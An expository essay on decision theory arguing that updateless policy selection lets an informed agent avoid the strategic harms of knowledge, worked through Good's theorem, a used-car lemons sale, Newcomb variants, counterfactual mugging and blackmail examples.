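# Updateless Commitment as a Substitute for Staying Ignorant

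## Why would a rational agent ever prefer not to know?

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected utility of deciding after learning something, minus the expected utility of deciding without it. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this value is never negative when the information is free, under conditions that look mild. Yet agents sometimes have good reason to stay ignorant. One reason is strategic, because other parties can foresee how knowing something will change what an agent does, and they adjust before it acts.

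An agent that prefers not to know something can refuse to learn it. Or it can learn it and still carry out the plan that looked best beforehand, as updateless decision theories recommend. Whether following such a plan can substitute for ignorance depends on how the knowledge would harm the agent. The harm is easiest to understand by comparison with the standard case, in which knowledge does none.

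### Expected utility, priors and policies

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a company or a computer program. It is unsure which state the world is in, so it gives each possible state a probability. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities in the possible states, weighted by the probability of each state. The theory does not require agents to calculate this. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that an agent whose preferences meet a few coherence conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*).

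The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before the information arrives. Under the standard rule, conditionalization, an agent that observes e sets its new probability of a state s to the prior probability of s and e together, divided by the prior probability of e.

Suppose someone owns a used car that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good car is worth 60 to the owner and a bad one is worth 0, so the car is worth 30 in expectation (utility here is just money). A stranger has offered 40 for it, and the offer will stay open whatever the owner finds out. Selling without inspecting it therefore gains 10 in expectation. A free inspection would reveal whether the car is good.

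With the inspection available, the owner can choose among four policies. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation an agent might make.

| Policy | Gain if the car is good | Gain if the car is bad | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell either way | −20 | +40 | +10 |
| Keep a good car, sell a bad one | 0 | +40 | +20 |
| Sell a good car, keep a bad one | −20 | 0 | −10 |
| Keep either way | 0 | 0 | 0 |

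Selling either way counts as a policy even though it ignores the inspection. Ahmed and Salow make the same point in *Don't Look Now* about a bettor who may let a bet depend on the weather. The bettor's options include making the same bet in rain and sunshine. This is why having more policies to choose from cannot hurt. The owner who inspects picks the policy worth 20 and would get only 10 without inspecting, so the inspection is worth 10.

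### Good's theorem

Good was answering a question the philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked in 1957, which was why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. A horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey is riding, and another given that fact and many more, and each is correct relative to its own evidence. Good gave the practical answer that an agent that uses more evidence expects to choose better. Torsell traces the same idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson, and Savage's own book.

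The proof takes a few lines. Write P(s, e) for the prior probability that the state is s and the observation is e, and u(a, s) for the utility of act a in state s. Let

g(a, e) = Σₛ P(s, e) · u(a, s)

which is the part of act a's expected utility that comes from the cases where the agent would observe e. An agent that decides without looking has to settle on one act for all observations, so the best it can expect is

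V(blind) = maxₐ Σₑ g(a, e).

An agent that looks first can fit its act to the observation. After seeing e it picks the act with the highest expected utility by its new probabilities. Weighting each of these results by the prior probability of e, and adding them up, gives

V(look) = Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e).

Let a* be the best blind act. For every observation e, the best act for e does at least as well as a*, so maxₐ g(a, e) ≥ g(a*, e). Summing over all observations gives V(look) ≥ V(blind). The two are equal only when a* remains a best choice after every observation that could occur.

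In the car example, selling contributes −10 from the cases where the inspection finds a good car and +20 from the cases where it finds a bad one, while keeping contributes 0 from both. The blind owner has to make the same choice in both cases, so the best available total is 10, from selling. The informed owner can keep a good car and sell a bad one, for a total of 0 + 20 = 20.

Savage thought the conclusion almost obvious. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes his reason: "the person is free to ignore the observation." An agent that has made the observation can still do anything it could have done without it. The theorem only concerns what the agent should expect beforehand, so a particular observation can still mislead the agent or turn out badly.

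### What the theorem takes for granted

Good's inequality follows from arithmetic, so anyone who wants to reject its conclusion has to question its assumptions. It assumes that the information is "free", meaning that acquiring it takes no money or time and forgoes no opportunities, and that merely having it does not affect the agent's utility.

Looking must also not affect which state obtains. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms illustrates a violation with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed. Asked for the last time whether he is sure it is dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check. The choice that follows must not affect the state either, and neither the looking nor the choice may affect which signal the agent receives.

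The agent must also trust its later self, because the formula for V(look) assumes the agent is certain that it will conditionalize correctly and then choose the best act by its new probabilities. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who has good reason to avoid evidence because he reads it perfectly and then picks the worst option available.

The proof also assumes that the possible observations are mutually exclusive and that the agent learns exactly which one occurred. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with no markings and a single hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. A glance tells the agent where the hand points to within one step. Two bets cost 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the position is odd, and the other pays a dollar if it is even. Before looking, the agent thinks odd and even equally likely and buys neither bet. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves open 52, 53 and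 54. Two of these are even, so the agent puts the chance of an even number at two thirds, buys that bet and loses. Wherever the hand points, an agent that looks will buy the losing bet. The agent can work this out in advance, so it should not look.

Whether perception can be like this is disputed, because the case requires that the agent cannot tell exactly which evidence it has received. If it could, it would infer the position at once. Good's proof also depends on expected utility theory. Under some rival theories, a rational agent can dislike variation in its prospects more than expected utility theory permits, or hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. In several of these theories, the theorem fails even when no other agent is involved.

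### Causal and evidential decision theory

Decision theorists disagree about what it means for states to be independent of an act, and Newcomb's problem illustrates the disagreement. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Suppose the predictor is right nine times in ten.

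Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an act by what it is evidence for, weighting each outcome by the probability of the state given the act, P(s | a). Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so EDT values taking one box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000. Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an act by what it causes, using the plain probability P(s) for whatever the act cannot influence. The million is already in place or absent, so taking both boxes brings $1,000 more in either case, and CDT recommends taking both.

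Good's theorem fails for EDT, as Skyrms shows with a small change to the problem. The experimenter offers the agent a free look inside the opaque box and warns that the predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. Once the agent has seen the contents, its choice is no longer evidence about them, so even EDT recommends taking both boxes. The agent can foresee that it will take both boxes if it looks, and most people who do that find the opaque box empty. By EDT's calculation, looking lowers the agent's expected payoff from $900,000 to $101,000, so the agent declines.

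Looking is worth nothing to a CDT agent, because it takes both boxes whether or not it looks. Skyrms shows that the theorem holds for CDT in general, as long as the information is free and reveals only which state obtains. But the CDT agent avoids being hurt by looking because it already expects the poorer result. The proof also assumes that looking does not affect the state. When looking causes other people to behave differently, CDT can recommend ignorance too.

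### When the buyer knows that the seller knows

In another version of the example, a buyer who thinks replaces the standing offer for the car. The car is worth 80 to the buyer if it is good and 20 if it is bad. Either way, this is 20 more than it is worth to the seller, so every sale creates a gain of 20 to share. The two sides set the price midway between the car's expected value to the buyer and its expected value to the seller.

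If neither the seller nor the buyer knows the car's quality, the seller values it at 30 and the buyer at 50. They trade at 40, and each gains 10.

Now let the seller inspect the car, and let the buyer know about the inspection but not its result. The price of 40 no longer works. A seller who knows the car is good will not sell it for less than 60, so a seller who accepts 40 must have a bad car, which is worth only 20 to the buyer. A price of 60 fails too, because the seller would then sell either kind of car, and the buyer, who cannot tell which it is, would expect it to be worth only 50. Only a bad car can be sold, at a price of 10. Each side gains 10 if the car is bad and nothing if it is good, for an expected gain of 5. The free inspection has a value of −5 to the seller and also leaves the buyer 5 worse off.

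Two variations help to locate the damage.

| Who knows the car's quality | What they trade | Seller's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Either car, at 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Seller, and the buyer knows this | Bad car only, at 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Seller, and the buyer does not suspect it | Bad car only, at 40 | 20 | −10 |
| Both | Good car at 70, bad car at 10 | 10 | 10 |

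When the buyer suspects nothing, the seller is in the same position as with the standing offer, and the inspection is worth 10 to the seller, as Good's theorem implies. The seller has the same information in the two middle rows, and only the buyer's belief about it differs. The economist Martin Osborne, whom Wheeler quotes, makes the same point about games in general, that extra information can hurt a player when the other players know she has it. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues that the usual comparison between a game with an ignorant player and a game with an informed one actually compares two different games. If both are placed inside one larger game, so that one player's information improves and nobody else's changes, that player cannot end up worse off at equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone).

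The last row of the table shows that knowledge does not in itself prevent the trade. If the seller can prove the car's quality with a certificate or a warranty, both sides recover their 10. Wheeler points out another remedy, which is to make the dealers as ignorant as their customers. In this example, ignorance works as well as full disclosure.

The example simplifies the model in Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), where car quality ranges continuously from 0 to 2 and each car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer as to its owner. At any price p up to 2, the owners willing to sell have cars of average quality p/2. Buyers value those cars at only three quarters of p, so no car sells at any price, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. When both sides have the same information, trade resumes. With only two grades of car, the loss is smaller because the bad one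 still sells.

Better-informed sellers do not always shrink a market, however. Levin (2001), in *Information and the Market for Lemons*, found that a seller's extra information makes buyers warier but can also shift what sellers are willing to supply, and that the volume of trade depends on which effect is larger. Whether knowledge does strategic harm therefore has to be established case by case. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, constructed games in which information helps everyone, helps only the player who receives it, helps only the player who does not, or hurts both. The car sale is of the last kind. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, credit the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that gathering information can leave people worse off because of how others respond.

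### Disliking the knowledge, or distrusting oneself

People avoid knowledge for other reasons too, which are easily confused with the seller's. A passenger arriving at a theatre to see a murder mystery might well tip generously if the taxi driver threatened to reveal the ending otherwise. Knowing the murderer's name would not distort any later decision the passenger makes, or change how other people in the theatre behave towards them. The only harm is that it would spoil the play, so the information is not free in Good's terms. No plan for what to do after hearing the name would bring back the suspense.

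Other agents avoid information because they expect to handle it badly. Skyrms gives the example of Ulysses, who believes that the sirens' song will persuade him that the rocks are safe. If someone regards a coming change of mind as real learning, then supposing that they will later give a claim a probability of one in ten, they give it that probability now. Ulysses fails this condition because, even supposing that he will come to think the rocks probably harmless, he still thinks them dangerous. He therefore arranges both to keep the song out and to make himself unable to steer if it gets through. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that even an agent that is only unsure whether it will update correctly can be rationally required to refuse free information.

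The seller of the car has neither problem. The seller does not mind knowing, will draw the right conclusion from the inspection, and will then choose the best act given the new probabilities. This competence hurts the seller because the buyer can count on it. A seller who was sure to ignore the inspection could still get 40.

Savage remarked that an agent is free to ignore an observation, and the seller could do so here by inspecting the car and then selling it at 40 whatever the result. Under the prior, this policy has an expected gain of 10, the same as selling without inspecting, and the buyer would have no reason to lower the price if the seller could be relied on to follow it. But half the time, the seller would have to sell for 40 a car that they now know is worth 60. Staying ignorant avoids that situation, but it leaves the seller without information that may be useful for other purposes,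 such as judging whether the car is safe to drive. The remaining question is whether the seller can learn the truth and still gain 10.

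## How does choosing a policy in advance remove the harm?

The seller can learn the truth and still gain 10 by following the policy that was best before the inspection, provided the buyer can tell that the seller decides this way. Now that the car has turned out to be good, the seller does what that policy prescribes for a good car, rather than choosing the act that is best given this knowledge.

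### Choosing by the prior

An agent is updateful if it chooses each act by the probabilities it holds after all its observations so far. It is updateless if it chooses each act as part of the policy that is best by its prior, even after it has learned more. The updateless method is also known as policy selection, and it fits in one formula. Let π be a policy, so that π(e) is the act it assigns to observation e. Let w be a complete description of how things might go, including what other parties do, and let U(w) be its utility. The value of a policy is

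EU(π) = Σ P(w | π) · U(w), summed over all worlds w,

where P(w | π) is the prior probability of world w if the agent follows π. The agent picks the policy π* with the highest EU and then acts on it. In Good's set-up, a policy could change the outcome only through the agent's own act. Here it can also change what others do, since they may have forecast it.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes an agent that first calculates EU(π) for every policy without using any observation, and remembers the best policy, π*. When observation e arrives, the agent looks up π*(e) and does that, without calculating expected utility again. "In advance" therefore refers to the probabilities the agent uses, not to when it does the calculation. An agent that meets a situation it has never thought about can still work out, on the spot, which policy was best by its prior.

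An updateless agent still responds to what it sees. The computer scientist Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory (UDT), gave an example in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An urn contains five red and five white balls, and someone draws them one at a time. Before each draw, a program has to output the probability that the next ball is red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. No step in the program revises a probability, but the policy with the highest average score gives the same numbers as conditionalization. That policy is to output the share of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two.

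The agreement holds whenever nothing in the world responds to the policy except through the act itself. In that case the value of a policy splits into separate parts, one for each observation:

EU(π) = Σₑ g(π(e), e),

with g as in Good's proof. The agent can then maximise each part on its own. The act that maximises g(a, e) is also the best act by the probabilities held after seeing e, because dividing by P(e) does not change which act comes out on top. Updateful and updateless agents therefore behave identically in most everyday decisions, and as Soares and Fallenstein (2014) note in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, conditioning on one's observations is usually the best policy. The two kinds of agent part ways when an act planned for one observation affects what happens elsewhere.

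### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. A predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, the predictor asks the agent for 100. After tails, it pays the agent 1,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the 100 after heads. The agent knows the rules and has good reason to trust the predictor. (Nesov's version has a reward of 10,000, which makes paying worth 4,950 in expectation, and swaps heads and tails.) If the predictor is never wrong, the policies of paying and refusing compare as follows.

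| Policy | Result after heads | Result after tails | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −100 | +1,000 | 450 |
| Refuse if asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An updateful agent that sees heads gives tails a probability of zero. It then expects paying to cost 100 and bring in nothing, so it refuses. The predictor can foresee this, so the agent also receives nothing after tails. An updateless agent is just as certain that the coin landed heads, but it pays because the policy worth 450 includes paying after heads.

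Even an updateful agent will authorise the payment if it has to authorise or block it before the coin is tossed and before the predictor examines the agent. Its expected payoff is then 450. If it sees how the coin landed before deciding, its expected payoff falls to 0, so the information has a value of −450. An updateless agent expects 450 whether or not it sees the coin first.

According to the LessWrong wiki's page *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025), a CDT agent agrees to pay only if asked before the predictor has examined it, because its answer can't cause the forecast after that. An EDT agent agrees at any time before it sees the coin, if it regards its answer as evidence about the forecast. Both refuse once they have seen heads. The page mentions an exception for agents that suspect they might be the predictor's simulation. Such an agent can have reason to pay under CDT or EDT, because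 its answer might trigger the reward.

The predictor does not have to be perfect. Suppose it is right with probability q, whatever the agent's policy. A policy of paying is then worth 500q − 50, and a policy of refusing is worth 500(1 − q), because an agent that would refuse still receives the 500 when the predictor is wrong. Paying is better when q exceeds 0.55. At 90% accuracy, paying is worth 400 and refusing is worth 50.

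Whether the agent should pay also depends on which predictors it thought it might meet. A reader of Nesov's post proposed an opposite predictor, one that rewards agents who would have refused to pay the first. Another reader worked out the consequences, using rewards ten times the size of the payment, as here. If p is the chance of meeting the opposite predictor, paying is worth 450(1 − p) and refusing is worth 1,000p, so the agent should pay only if p is below 9/29, or about 31%. The method still works, since an updateless agent includes the opposite predictor in its prior from the start. But "pay when asked" is not a rule of updateless decision theory, because a different prior can reverse the result.

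Policy selection changes how the agent decides whether to pay, without any outside device forcing the choice. Binding would take that later choice away. Nesov considered one form of binding, a contract with a third party that would cost the agent $1,000 for refusing, and ruled it out because the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed.

### From resolute choice to functional decision theory

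Philosophers had defended something similar well before 2009. Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that a person can rationally settle on a plan and carry it out even at points where they would choose differently if deciding afresh. He called this resolute choice. Soares and Fallenstein credit David Gauthier with advocating in 1994 that people choose among whole policies.

Dai treated both the agent and the world as computer programs. The agent has to decide what to output for a given input, and the world may run the agent's program in several places. Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a few lines of code. After heads, the code runs the agent's program on the input "heads" and deducts 100 if the output is to pay. After tails, it runs a predictor on the same program and input, and adds the reward if the predicted output is to pay. The agent's output for "heads" therefore matters in both branches.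 An agent that compares outputs by their effect on the whole world program will pay if the predictor is accurate enough, and it never rules out the tails branch.

The philosopher Christopher Meacham reached a closely related theory by another route in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010). Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had described agents whom standard decision theory leads into disaster, one choice at a time, if they cannot bind themselves. They defended the theory by arguing that a rule is not at fault if it fails only because agents cannot bind themselves. Meacham suggested rejecting this defence. Under his alternative, cohesive decision theory, agents act as they would initially have wanted to bind themselves to act. The theory has a causal and an evidential version.

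Functional decision theory (FDT; Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. A competent predictor has in effect computed the same function, so its prediction matches the decision, just as two calculators give the same answer to the same sum. An FDT agent in Newcomb's problem therefore reasons that if its output were different, the prediction would have been different too.

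These theories disagree about how to work out P(w | π), the probability of a world if the agent follows a policy. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) helps to separate this dispute from the question of updating by describing FDT as CDT with two changes. The first is that the agent chooses a decision rule instead of a single act, without conditioning on what it has observed. The second is that it counts logical consequences as well as physical ones. The second change matters when an agent faces an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. An FDT agent cooperates because one program cannot give two different answers, whereas a CDT agent treats the copy's choice as independent and betrays it. The first change can be enough when a predictor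 responds to the agent's policy, and an updateless version of CDT will often act as FDT does. The case for policy selection as a substitute for ignorance depends on the first change, so it does not require a view about logical consequences.

### Where Good's proof breaks

In Good's proof, each observation carries the same weight for the informed agent as for the blind one. That step fails if the chance of making an observation depends on what the agent would do after making it.

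Yudkowsky and Soares take a variant of Newcomb's problem from the computer scientist Gary Drescher that shows the failure in numbers. Both boxes are now transparent, and one contains $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the other only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose its predictions are right 99% of the time.

| Policy | Chance that the large box is full | Payoff if full | Payoff if empty | Expected payoff |
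|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes whatever is in them | 1% | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Leave the $1,000 whatever is in them | 99% | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Leave the $1,000 only if the large box is full | 99% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |

An updateful agent that looks at the boxes follows the first policy, since taking both brings $1,000 more whether the large box is full or empty. A blindfolded agent must do the same thing whatever the boxes contain, and its better option is the second policy. The first policy pays more than the second in both payoff columns, but it is worth $979,000 less overall because following it makes a full large box rare.

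The third policy is the best of the three, and only an agent that looks can follow it. It protects the agent as well as the blindfold does, and the agent also collects $1,000 on the rare occasions when the predictor has made a mistake, which adds $10 on average.

This set-up is circular because the agent's acts depend on its observations, while the chances of those observations depend on its acts. Valuing a policy therefore requires a set of chances consistent with the acts the policy leads to. If the chances vary smoothly with the acts, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that every policy has at least one such set. There may be more than one, so a full description of a problem may also have to specify which set applies.

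Counterfactual mugging differs slightly. The coin is fair whatever the agent does, but the payoff after tails depends on what the agent plans to do after heads. In the car sale, the seller observes both the car's quality and the buyer's offer, and the chance of being offered 40 depends on whether the seller would accept it for a good car. In all three cases, the value of a policy no longer splits into independent parts, one for each observation. An updateful agent maximises each part separately and misses how each act affects the other parts.

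### Why the best informed policy is never worse

Comparing whole policies repairs the proof. An ignorant agent cannot tell the observations apart, so it can only follow constant policies, which prescribe the same act whatever the observation would have been. An informed agent can follow any policy, including every constant one, because it can always do the same thing regardless of what it sees. The best member of a set is at least as good as the best member of any part of the set. Hence

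max EU(π) over all policies ≥ max EU(π) over constant policies.

The difference between the two sides is the value of information for an agent that selects policies, and it cannot be negative. It is positive whenever some policy that responds to the observation does better than every policy that does not. The argument still holds if the ignorant agent has other evidence, since the informed agent can respond to that evidence and ignore the rest.

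This is Savage's remark that a person is free to ignore an observation, applied to policies instead of acts. The argument does not require the value of a policy to split into parts, so it holds however the world depends on the policy. An informed agent's best policy is also at least as good as updateful choice, because what an updateful agent does after each observation is itself a policy that the informed agent could adopt. Soares and Fallenstein likewise observe that an agent using policy selection can always act as if it were conditioning on its observations, while the reverse is not true. Neither ignorance nor updateful choice is always better than the other. With a standing offer for the car, the updateful seller who looks gets 20 and the ignorant one gets 10, but with transparent boxes, the updateful agent that looks does far worse than the blindfolded one.

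The proof is short because four conditions carry most of the weight.

- The world responds to the agent's policy and not to the fact that the agent knows something. The proof gives a constant policy the same value whether an ignorant or an informed agent follows it. A buyer who refuses to deal with anyone who has inspected a car, whatever their policy, would break this condition.
- Learning and computing are free. Looking costs nothing, and neither does working out which policy is best.
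- The prior stays fixed. Both sides of the inequality use the same prior, and the result only says what the agent should expect by that prior.
- The agent complies. EU(π) is the value of actually following π, including after the observations where doing so hurts. An agent that means to pay 100 until it sees heads, and then refuses, never had the paying policy, and an accurate predictor treats it accordingly.

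Within these limits, an agent that selects policies has no reason to pay for a blindfold.

### Whole policies instead of single acts

Yudkowsky and Soares had already made a similar claim for FDT. One of their three arguments for leaving the $1,000 behind in the transparent Newcomb problem is that an EDT agent would pay to avoid seeing the boxes, although economists generally hold that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make it worse off. They write that FDT agents do not give information negative expected value, as "a side effect of always acting as they would have precommitted to act." They think of information as a tool, so an agent should not have to fear a message it expects to be a lie, because it can ignore the message. However, they do not treat this argument as decisive by itself. They would probably endorse blinding oneself if it really did bring more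 utility in some situations, and they are persuaded because FDT agents end up with more utility.

The paper states the claim about information without proving it. Comparing policies proves it, but only for an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. FDT's main formula selects a single act in response to the observation received, without updating the underlying model. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that compares policies, and that the difference matters in some multi-agent problems.

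Dai's theory went through the same correction. The original version, now called UDT 1.0, used the prior to evaluate one act at a time. In February 2010, Dai published UDT 1.1, which fixed this by comparing complete policies. McAllister's formula describes this later version. The LessWrong wiki illustrates the fault in UDT 1.0 with a game. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and lets the agent choose between $10 and $20. A simulation of the agent sees the opposite result and gets the same choice. If the two answers differ, the agent gets nothing.

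The best policy is to choose $20 in both cases. But an agent that evaluates only its act after heads has to guess what it would do after tails. If it thinks it would choose $10 there with probability r, then choosing $10 now is worth 10r and choosing $20 is worth 20(1 − r). If r is above two thirds, it chooses $10, and it may reason the same way after tails. If neither the agent nor the simulation sees the coin, they have the same input and must give the same answer, so the agent takes $20. Seeing the coin can therefore cost a UDT 1.0 agent $10, even though the coin doesn't affect what the money is worth. Reasoning from the prior is not enough to make information harmless if the agent still chooses each act separately.

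### Agents without a single prior

Comparing policies also restores Good's result for some agents that hold a range of probabilities. In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, Iskandar (2026) considers cautious agents that compute each policy's expected payoff under every probability distribution their evidence leaves open, then choose the policy whose lowest expected payoff is highest. Iskandar proves that information never has negative value for these agents if they may use policies that ignore it. Without those policies, the value can be negative.

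In Iskandar's example there is a signal, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a hidden state, which is also 0 or 1. The agent can accept or decline a bet that wins 1 if the state matches the signal and loses 1 if it does not. The evidence leaves open the hypothesis that the state always matches the signal, the hypothesis that it never does, and any mixture of the two. Before seeing the signal, the agent can decline and be sure of 0. Now suppose it sees the signal and must bet after one value and decline after the other. If the state never matches the signal, the agent loses 1 half the time, so either policy has a rating of −1/2. Free information has lowered the agent's rating by 1/2. Once the agent may decline whatever the signal is, the rating returns to 0.

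Iskandar cites earlier work in which aversion to information arises, and does not present this as a new general theorem about it. It adds that the argument for informed policies requires neither a single prior nor maximising an average. The argument works with any method of scoring policies that gives a policy of ignoring the signal the same score as acting without one. The example has no predictor, so it does not test that requirement where the harm is strategic. In such cases the two scores are the same only if other parties respond to the policy alone.

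### The car sale with a visible policy

So far, the seller's inspection has mattered only for the sale. Suppose that a seller who knows the car is bad also stops driving it in the meantime and avoids a loss of 4. Half of the cars are bad, so this use of the knowledge is worth 2 on average.

The seller adopts a policy of selling the car at an offer of 40 whether it is good or bad, and selling only a bad car at any lower offer above zero. The buyer can see the policy but not the inspection result. If the buyer offers 40, they get a car worth 50 on average, for an expected gain of 10. If they offer 10, they get a car only when it is bad, and gain 10 half the time, for an expected gain of 5. The buyer therefore offers 40. As before, the two sides set the price midway between their valuations, so neither tries to use a policy to demand a larger share.

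| Seller | What they trade | Seller's gain from the sale | Saving from the knowledge | Seller's total | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Either car, at 40 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Informed and updateful | Bad car only, at 10 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Informed, with a visible policy of selling at 40 | Either car, at 40 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 10 |

The informed seller with a visible policy makes the same trades as the ignorant seller and keeps the saving. The buyer is equally well off with either seller, so has no reason to object to the inspection. A seller who cannot avoid updating would still do better by 3 by staying ignorant, and so has good reason to skip the inspection.

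Compared with updateful choice, the policy loses 20 when the car is good, because the seller gives up a car worth 60 for 40. When the car is bad, the policy gains 30, because the price is 40 instead of 10. The two cases are equally likely, so the policy gains 5 on average. In counterfactual mugging, too, accepting a loss in one branch secures a larger gain in the other.

All of this depends on whether the buyer can tell what policy the seller follows. If the buyer knows about the inspection but not the policy, the offer is 10. Under the policy, the seller then sells only a bad car, and the total is 7, the same as for an updateful seller. A seller who could fake the policy would do best, with a total of 22 from selling only bad cars at 40, but a buyer who forecasts the seller accurately would not offer 40.

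Instead of selling at 40, the seller could adopt another visible policy worth 12, asking 70 for a good car and 10 for a bad one. A buyer who can see that the seller always does this can tell the car's quality from the price, without a certificate or a warranty. Each side then gains 10 from either car, and the seller again saves 2. The seller never has to sell a good car for less than it is worth, but is now tempted to ask 70 for a bad one, because a trusting buyer would pay it.

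## How does this work against blackmail and for promises?

Ignorance has two familiar strategic uses. Someone who never reads a threat has no reason to give in to it, so a blackmailer gains nothing by sending one. Someone who must decide whether to pay before learning whether the other side has delivered cannot take the benefit and then refuse to pay. An updateless agent can get both advantages while staying informed, though how much it gains depends on how accurately the other party predicts its behavior.

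### Four ways to deal with a blackmailer

Suppose a blackmailer can do 1,000 worth of harm to an agent. It sends a letter demanding 100 only to agents it predicts will pay, and its predictions are right with probability q. If an agent receives the letter and does not pay, the blackmailer always carries out the harm. An agent that would pay therefore receives the letter with probability q and expects to lose 100q. An agent that would not pay receives it only when the prediction is wrong, and expects to lose 1,000(1 − q).

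Four agents face this blackmailer. Each also gets ordinary mail, such as bills and appointments, which is worth 30 to an agent that reads it. In the first case, q is 99%.

The non-reader never opens its mail, so it cannot meet a blackmailer's demand. The blackmailer usually foresees this and leaves it alone. One time in a hundred, the blackmailer makes a mistake and threatens it anyway, and the non-reader loses 1,000, which averages out to a loss of 10. It also loses 30 by missing useful mail.

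The bound reader has placed its money with a trustee who will never release any to a blackmailer. This arrangement costs 5. The bound reader can open everything safely because it could not pay even if it wanted to. It loses 15 in all.

The updateful agent opens the letter, compares a loss of 100 with a loss of 1,000, and pays. The blackmailer can usually foresee that too, so the agent's expected loss is 99.

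The updateless reader compares policies instead. A policy of paying loses 99 on average and a policy of refusing loses 10, so the reader refuses, even on the rare occasion when a threat arrives by mistake. It doesn't need a trustee, and it still gets its ordinary mail.

| Agent | Expected loss if q = 99% | Expected loss if q = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Never opens its mail | 10 + 30 = 40 | 200 + 30 = 230 |
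| Reads, bound to refuse | 10 + 5 = 15 | 200 + 5 = 205 |
| Reads, updateful | 99 | 80 |
| Reads, updateless | 10 | 80 |

A less accurate blackmailer makes more mistaken threats, so refusing leads to larger losses. At 80% accuracy, the updateless reader pays, just as the updateful one does. Both lose less than 99 because a poor forecaster also overlooks some of the agents that would have paid. The non-reader cannot switch to paying. At 80%, an agent would not choose to hire the trustee, but one that had already done so would be stuck with the arrangement.

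At 99%, the updateful reader has good reason to envy the non-reader, who loses 59 less. It would pay up to 89 for a filter that destroyed threats and let everything else through. But if it follows CDT, it will buy the filter only before the blackmailer makes its prediction. Afterwards, CDT treats the threat as already sent or not sent, and the reader would lose 1,000 by leaving a threat unread but only 100 by reading it. The updateless reader would never pay for the filter, because it refuses to give in to threats anyway and the filter would destroy the one letter that could warn it of the coming harm.

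### How accurate the blackmailer has to be

Refusing is the better policy when 1,000(1 − q) is less than 100q, which means that q must exceed 10/11, or about 91%. For any harm and demand, the condition is

q > harm / (harm + demand).

The discussion of *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"*, a LessWrong post, includes a case in which paying means a loss of 1 and exposure a loss of 9, so refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer's predictions are right more than 9/10 of the time. That threshold falls to one half if the harm is only as large as the demand, and rises to about 99.9% if the harm is a thousand times as large. Small demands backed by enormous threats are therefore the hardest to refuse, because even a rare mistake by the blackmailer does great harm.

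This formula assumes that the blackmailer is equally good at recognising agents that would pay and agents that would refuse. Without that assumption, what matters is how often each kind receives a threat. Refusing is better if

(threat rate for refusers) / (threat rate for payers) < demand / harm.

In the example, refusers must receive less than a tenth as many threats as payers. Yudkowsky and Soares use a blackmailer that recognises every payer and makes mistakes only about refusers. It can start a program that will publish a secret and cost both sides $1,000,000, unless the victim wires $1,000 within a day. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens 0.09% of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average and an FDT agent refuses. At 0.11% it would cost $1,100, and the agent pays. (The paper prints this second rate as 0.011%, evidently a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.)

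A blackmailer that ignores predictions threatens payers and refusers equally often. Refusing can only save the agent money by making threats less likely, so against this blackmailer it is worse than paying whenever the harm exceeds the demand. Each threat costs a refuser 1,000 and a payer 100. An updateless agent that knows it faces such a blackmailer therefore pays, while the non-reader suffers the full harm.

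The agent may not know which kind of blackmailer it will meet. Suppose a share r of them threaten everyone, while the rest predict with 99% accuracy. Refusing then costs 10 + 990r and paying costs 99 + r, so the updateless agent refuses as long as r is below about 9%. If it can tell from the letter which kind sent it, it can do better by paying the indiscriminate ones and refusing the others. That gives blackmailers a reason to make themselves ignore predictions, which is how a commitment race can begin.

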